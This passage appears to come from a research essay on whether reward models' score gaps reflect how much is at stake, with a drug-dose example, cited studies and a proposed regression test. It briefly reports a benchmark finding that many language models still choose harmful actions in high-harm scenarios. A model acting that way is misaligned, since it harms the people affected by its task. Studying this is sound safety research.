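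A question about a drug might get three responses: a correct answer, the same answer with a typo, and a fluent answer with the wrong dose. If the correct answer scores 2.94 above the typo and 0.20 above the wrong dose, a weight of 100 turns these gaps into 294 and 20. Training would still penalise the typo far more than the wrong dose. If the wrong dose scores higher than the correct answer, a larger weight increases the pressure towards the wrong dose. Weighting therefore works much better for the self-harm prompt, where the model already ranks the responses correctly, than for the drug question.

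A reward model's average score for a prompt can't serve as the prompt's weight either, because changing the average doesn't change the spread. Prompt-level labels can still add useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models to match each prompt's average helpfulness rating. The responses these models scored in the top 30 percent across all prompts were 0.118 points better on a 0-to-4 scale than those chosen by a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without the averages.

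### Testing the gaps against rated stakes

No published study appears to test whether a Bradley–Terry reward model's gaps follow people's ratings of what is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum came closest by comparing implicit reward differences with willingness to pay on held-out pairs. Training on the willingness-to-pay amounts gave a mean squared error 56 percent lower than plain DPO did. But this measure also counts differences in scale as error, and only the first method learned the scale of the amounts. Unless the researchers rescaled the DPO rewards first, part of the improvement may come from the difference in scale.

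They also point out that the pooled amounts are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise around the gap for each pair but allows the gaps themselves to have any distribution across pairs.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model on responses ordered by how severely they violate a guideline. This model orders new pairs more accurately than the alternatives, but the test does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that language models avoid harm more often in scenarios that people rate as more harmful, though many still performed poorly in those scenarios. This behaviour depends on much more than a reward model's scores.

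A direct test would use pairs from all four cells of the earlier table. One group of annotators would choose between the responses without help. Specialists, who know about any error, would rate how much worse off people would be with the worse response. The tester would then fit

gap = a × log-odds of the annotators' choices + b × rated stakes,

with each gap measured in favour of the response that the specialists consider better. If b is close to zero, the gaps contain no information about stakes beyond what the choices already provide. Each pair needs many votes, because with only three or four the measured log-odds would be imprecise, and b could pick up differences in agreement that the votes had missed.

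Kaufmann and colleagues propose a simpler statistic for learned strength, the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted differences. It doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and a tester could adapt it to this question by using rated stakes as the true differences. But it ignores direction, so a reward model that scored a fatal dose far above the correct one would get credit for the wide gap. A tester should therefore also report how often the model ranks the high-stakes pairs correctly.
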